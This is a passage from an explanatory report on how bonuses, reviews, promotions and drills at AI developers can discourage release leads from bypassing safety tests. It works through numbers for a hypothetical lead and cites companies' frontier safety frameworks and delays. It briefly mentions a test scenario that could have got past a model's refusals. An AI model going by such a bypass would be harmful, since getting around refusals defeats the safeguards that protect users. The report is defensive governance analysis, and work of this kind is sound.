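The board could instead cancel the deferred half whenever a review finds that she bypassed a safety gate, whether or not anything went wrong. If the review catches 90% of bypasses, her expected cost rises by 0.90 × $25,000, or $22,500. That is 450 times as much, because bypasses are far more common than accidents that investigators can trace. She would still expect to gain $26,500 from the shortcut, or $4,000 if the company put the whole bonus at risk.

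These repairs aren't enough because Ines still gets nothing for waiting. If the company pays her the same $50,000 for a well-founded delay, she no longer earns more by going ahead.

| Terms of the bonus | Value to Ines of launching on Thursday | Value of waiting | Gain from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $49,000 | $0 | $49,000 |
| Half lost if investigators trace an accident to her | $48,950 | $0 | $48,950 |
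| Half lost if a review finds the bypass | $26,500 | $0 | $26,500 |
| Same bonus for a well-founded delay | $49,000 | $50,000 | −$1,000 |
| Review and delay bonus together | $26,500 | $50,000 | −$23,500 |

The delay bonus alone makes waiting better by only $1,000, and that assumes Ines is certain to be paid. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the company will accept her reasons for waiting, then waiting is worth $40,000 to her, and launching is again better by $9,000. Adding the review makes up for some of her distrust, because waiting is then better for her as long as she thinks the chance of acceptance is above 53% ($26,500/$50,000).

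The combination also lets the company keep some reward for speed. If it is sure to honour well-founded delays, it can pay up to $23,500 more for an on-time launch than for a delayed one without making the shortcut worthwhile again.

### What each repair invites

Once waiting pays as well as launching, some leads will delay without good reason, and each two-week delay costs Ines's company the $300,000 it would have gained by launching on time. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a delay is justified before the test results arrive. Most unfinished tests will find no fault. If the company paid only for delays that uncovered one, and one in ten did, waiting would be worth $5,000 to Ines on average, and she would again earn more by launching on time. A sound request for a delay would name the missing test and the result that would stop the launch. If the remaining scenarios are nearly the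 same as those already tested, she should be able to earn the same money by getting an open, justified waiver.

A review that can penalise the lead gives her a reason to hide the bypass. If marking the test complete lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 30%, her expected penalty falls by $15,000, from $22,500 to $7,500. The company can reduce this incentive by penalising concealment much more heavily than an honest but poorly justified waiver request. Reviewers should also rerun a few tests from the original logs, because a lead who is hiding something would submit a neat checklist.

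Reviewers' own incentives can affect what they report. If they need the vice-president's goodwill to keep their posts, they may find 90% of bypasses but report only half of those, which cuts the expected penalty to $11,250. Paying them for each bypass they report would instead encourage false reports. If they wrongly report a bypass in 5% of clean launches, a careful lead loses $1,250 per launch on average and needs a way to appeal.

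The board can check its reviewers by slipping ten invented release files with known bypasses into their work. A reviewer who catches 90% of bypasses on average would report seven or fewer of the ten only about 7% of the time, so a score of four would need explaining. For outside reviewers, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code usefully defines an "independent external" person as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions.

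Outside evaluators embedded in AI developers could do some of this reviewing. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). These evaluators could find bypassed gates, but they would need access to pay records to connect the bypasses to bonuses.

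### Repairs without money

A promotion is often worth more than a bonus, so a company that changes only its bonuses may leave the larger reward unchanged. Promotion panels could ask every candidate for release lead or above to describe a decision to stop, delay or continue a release, and judge it on what the candidate knew at the time. The form would then have a place for Ines's delay. A good decision to continue should earn the same credit as a good decision to stop, because if panels counted stops, candidates would have a reason to make unnecessary ones shortly before each promotion round.

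The biologists also need a manager who doesn't benefit from the launch. That manager should write their reviews, decide their promotions and control their budget, since moving them on the organisation chart will change little if the vice-president can still cut their funds. The EU Code partly supports this by making a company's governing bodies oversee whether people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. However, safety staff who work apart from the product team may hear about problems late, so they still need to attend its meetings and read its plans.

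Some drills should end with the company halting a real release process for an hour, with the executive who would normally object taking part. Trainees would learn whether they can stop a launch as well as whether they know the rule. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, says a safety culture lets a junior operator overrule a senior one when safety demands it. It warns against treating culture as a tool that a company can deploy, because speaking up changes an outcome only if authority, incentives and decision structures allow it. A drill therefore misleads trainees if they can halt a release during it but would need a vice-president's permission to do so afterwards.

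Finally, the company should review successful releases as carefully as failed ones. If 1% of shortcuts lead to a serious failure, reviewers who look only at failures will miss 99% of them. Reviewing a random quarter of all releases, with the same 90% detection rate, would catch 22.5% of the shortcuts. This is much better, but it would reduce the expected penalty on Ines's bonus to $5,625, so a company with only four launches a year should review them all.

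These reviews would also reveal near misses, such as the week when scenario 31 could have got past the model's refusals. The EU Code calls for near-miss data as part of reports on serious incidents, so a company that had only near misses would have no such report to put them in. Its own reviews may be the only place where anyone examines them.

### What AI developers have adopted

By late 2026, several developers had adopted some of the non-monetary fixes, at least in their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the governance commitments of twelve companies.

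| Repair | What the frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Drills | Nvidia committed to regular safety drills to test its emergency plans |
| Protection for dissent | Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its policy, and protection from retaliation |
| Separate risk officer | Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and it was unclear whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them |
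| Internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies scored zero |
| Risk culture | Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less |

Anthropic also promised that complaints about the risk officer could go to the board, which matters because that officer receives the other complaints. Anthropic released a new version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so an auditor should check which promises remain in the new version.

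The scores measure documents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* saw OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers as retaliation, and employees who agree will have little trust in a written policy.

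Anthropic's recent conduct is more informative than its documents. ABC News reported the company's announcement on November 30 in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of a willingness to wait than OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack.

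But a chief executive who delays a model takes much less personal risk than a release lead who asks for a delay. The staff transfers would be a good test of Anthropic's rewards. An auditor could compare the later ratings and promotions of the people who moved with those of similar colleagues who stayed on model development. If the people who moved advance more slowly, safety work is hurting their careers, whatever executives think of it.

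Amodei also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. According to Mathur, the proposal doesn't cover how developers pay or promote staff. The closest public example of fixing pay incentives is still Microsoft's decision to tie part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security. None of these measures gives a release lead the same bonus for a justified delay as for an on-time launch.

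### Introducing a repair team by team

If a company changes every bonus on the same day, it will struggle to tell what effect the change had. Suppose the larger developer has eight release teams. It picks four at random to get the new terms in January, and the other four get them in July. Random selection matters because teams that volunteer are likely to be careful already.

The company then compares the two groups over the same six months. It can measure the share of planned testing days that teams complete, counting the days planned in the first version of each plan. Accidents will be too rare to use as the measure. Suppose the share rises from 70% to 90% in the teams with the new bonus, and from 70% to 82% in the others. The new terms then account for about 8 of the 20 points, and something that affected both groups, perhaps publicity about the audit, accounts for the other 12.

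With only eight teams, chance could produce a gap like this. But there are 70 ways to choose four teams from eight, so if all four teams with the new bonus improve more than every other team, luck alone would produce that result only once in 70 draws. The July change is another check, because the remaining teams should then improve too.

Two things could bias the comparison. Leads still on the old terms may rush launches before July, which would make the new terms look better than they are. They may also start waiting after seeing a colleague praised for it, which would make the new terms look worse than they are.

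Before changing the rewards, the company should decide which side effects would make it revise them again. Recorded objections, delays and requests for waivers may rise at first, which can be a good sign if staff used to skip tests quietly. A rise in delays that reviewers reject is a bad sign, as is a test marked complete that fails when reviewers rerun it.

If unfinished tests stay as common, the board shouldn't immediately raise the penalty. Staff may not believe that the company will pay for a delay, in which case the first payment needs to be visible. They may also have stopped thinking of an unfinished test as a risk. A new bonus won't change that, and the company would do better to show them the evidence on failure rates and reconsider the precedent they have been citing.

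### When to audit again

An auditor can quickly check bonuses against the new terms after the first bonus round. Beliefs change more slowly, because staff have to see what happens to somebody who waits, so it makes sense to repeat the survey with the same questions after a year.

Promotions take the longest to assess. The larger developer produced 60 relevant cases in three years, so it would need nearly six years to produce the roughly 116 needed for a reliable comparison. A board can't wait that long to find out whether its changes work, so the auditor should read the individual promotion files every year and pool the figures across years. For this, the company needs to keep the files of people who leave.

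An earlier audit is justified if the company adopts a new bonus plan, appoints a new head of product, plans a share sale, or dismisses somebody who recently objected to a launch. An auditor who proposed the new terms has a stake in their success, so the board should ask somebody else to judge whether they worked.
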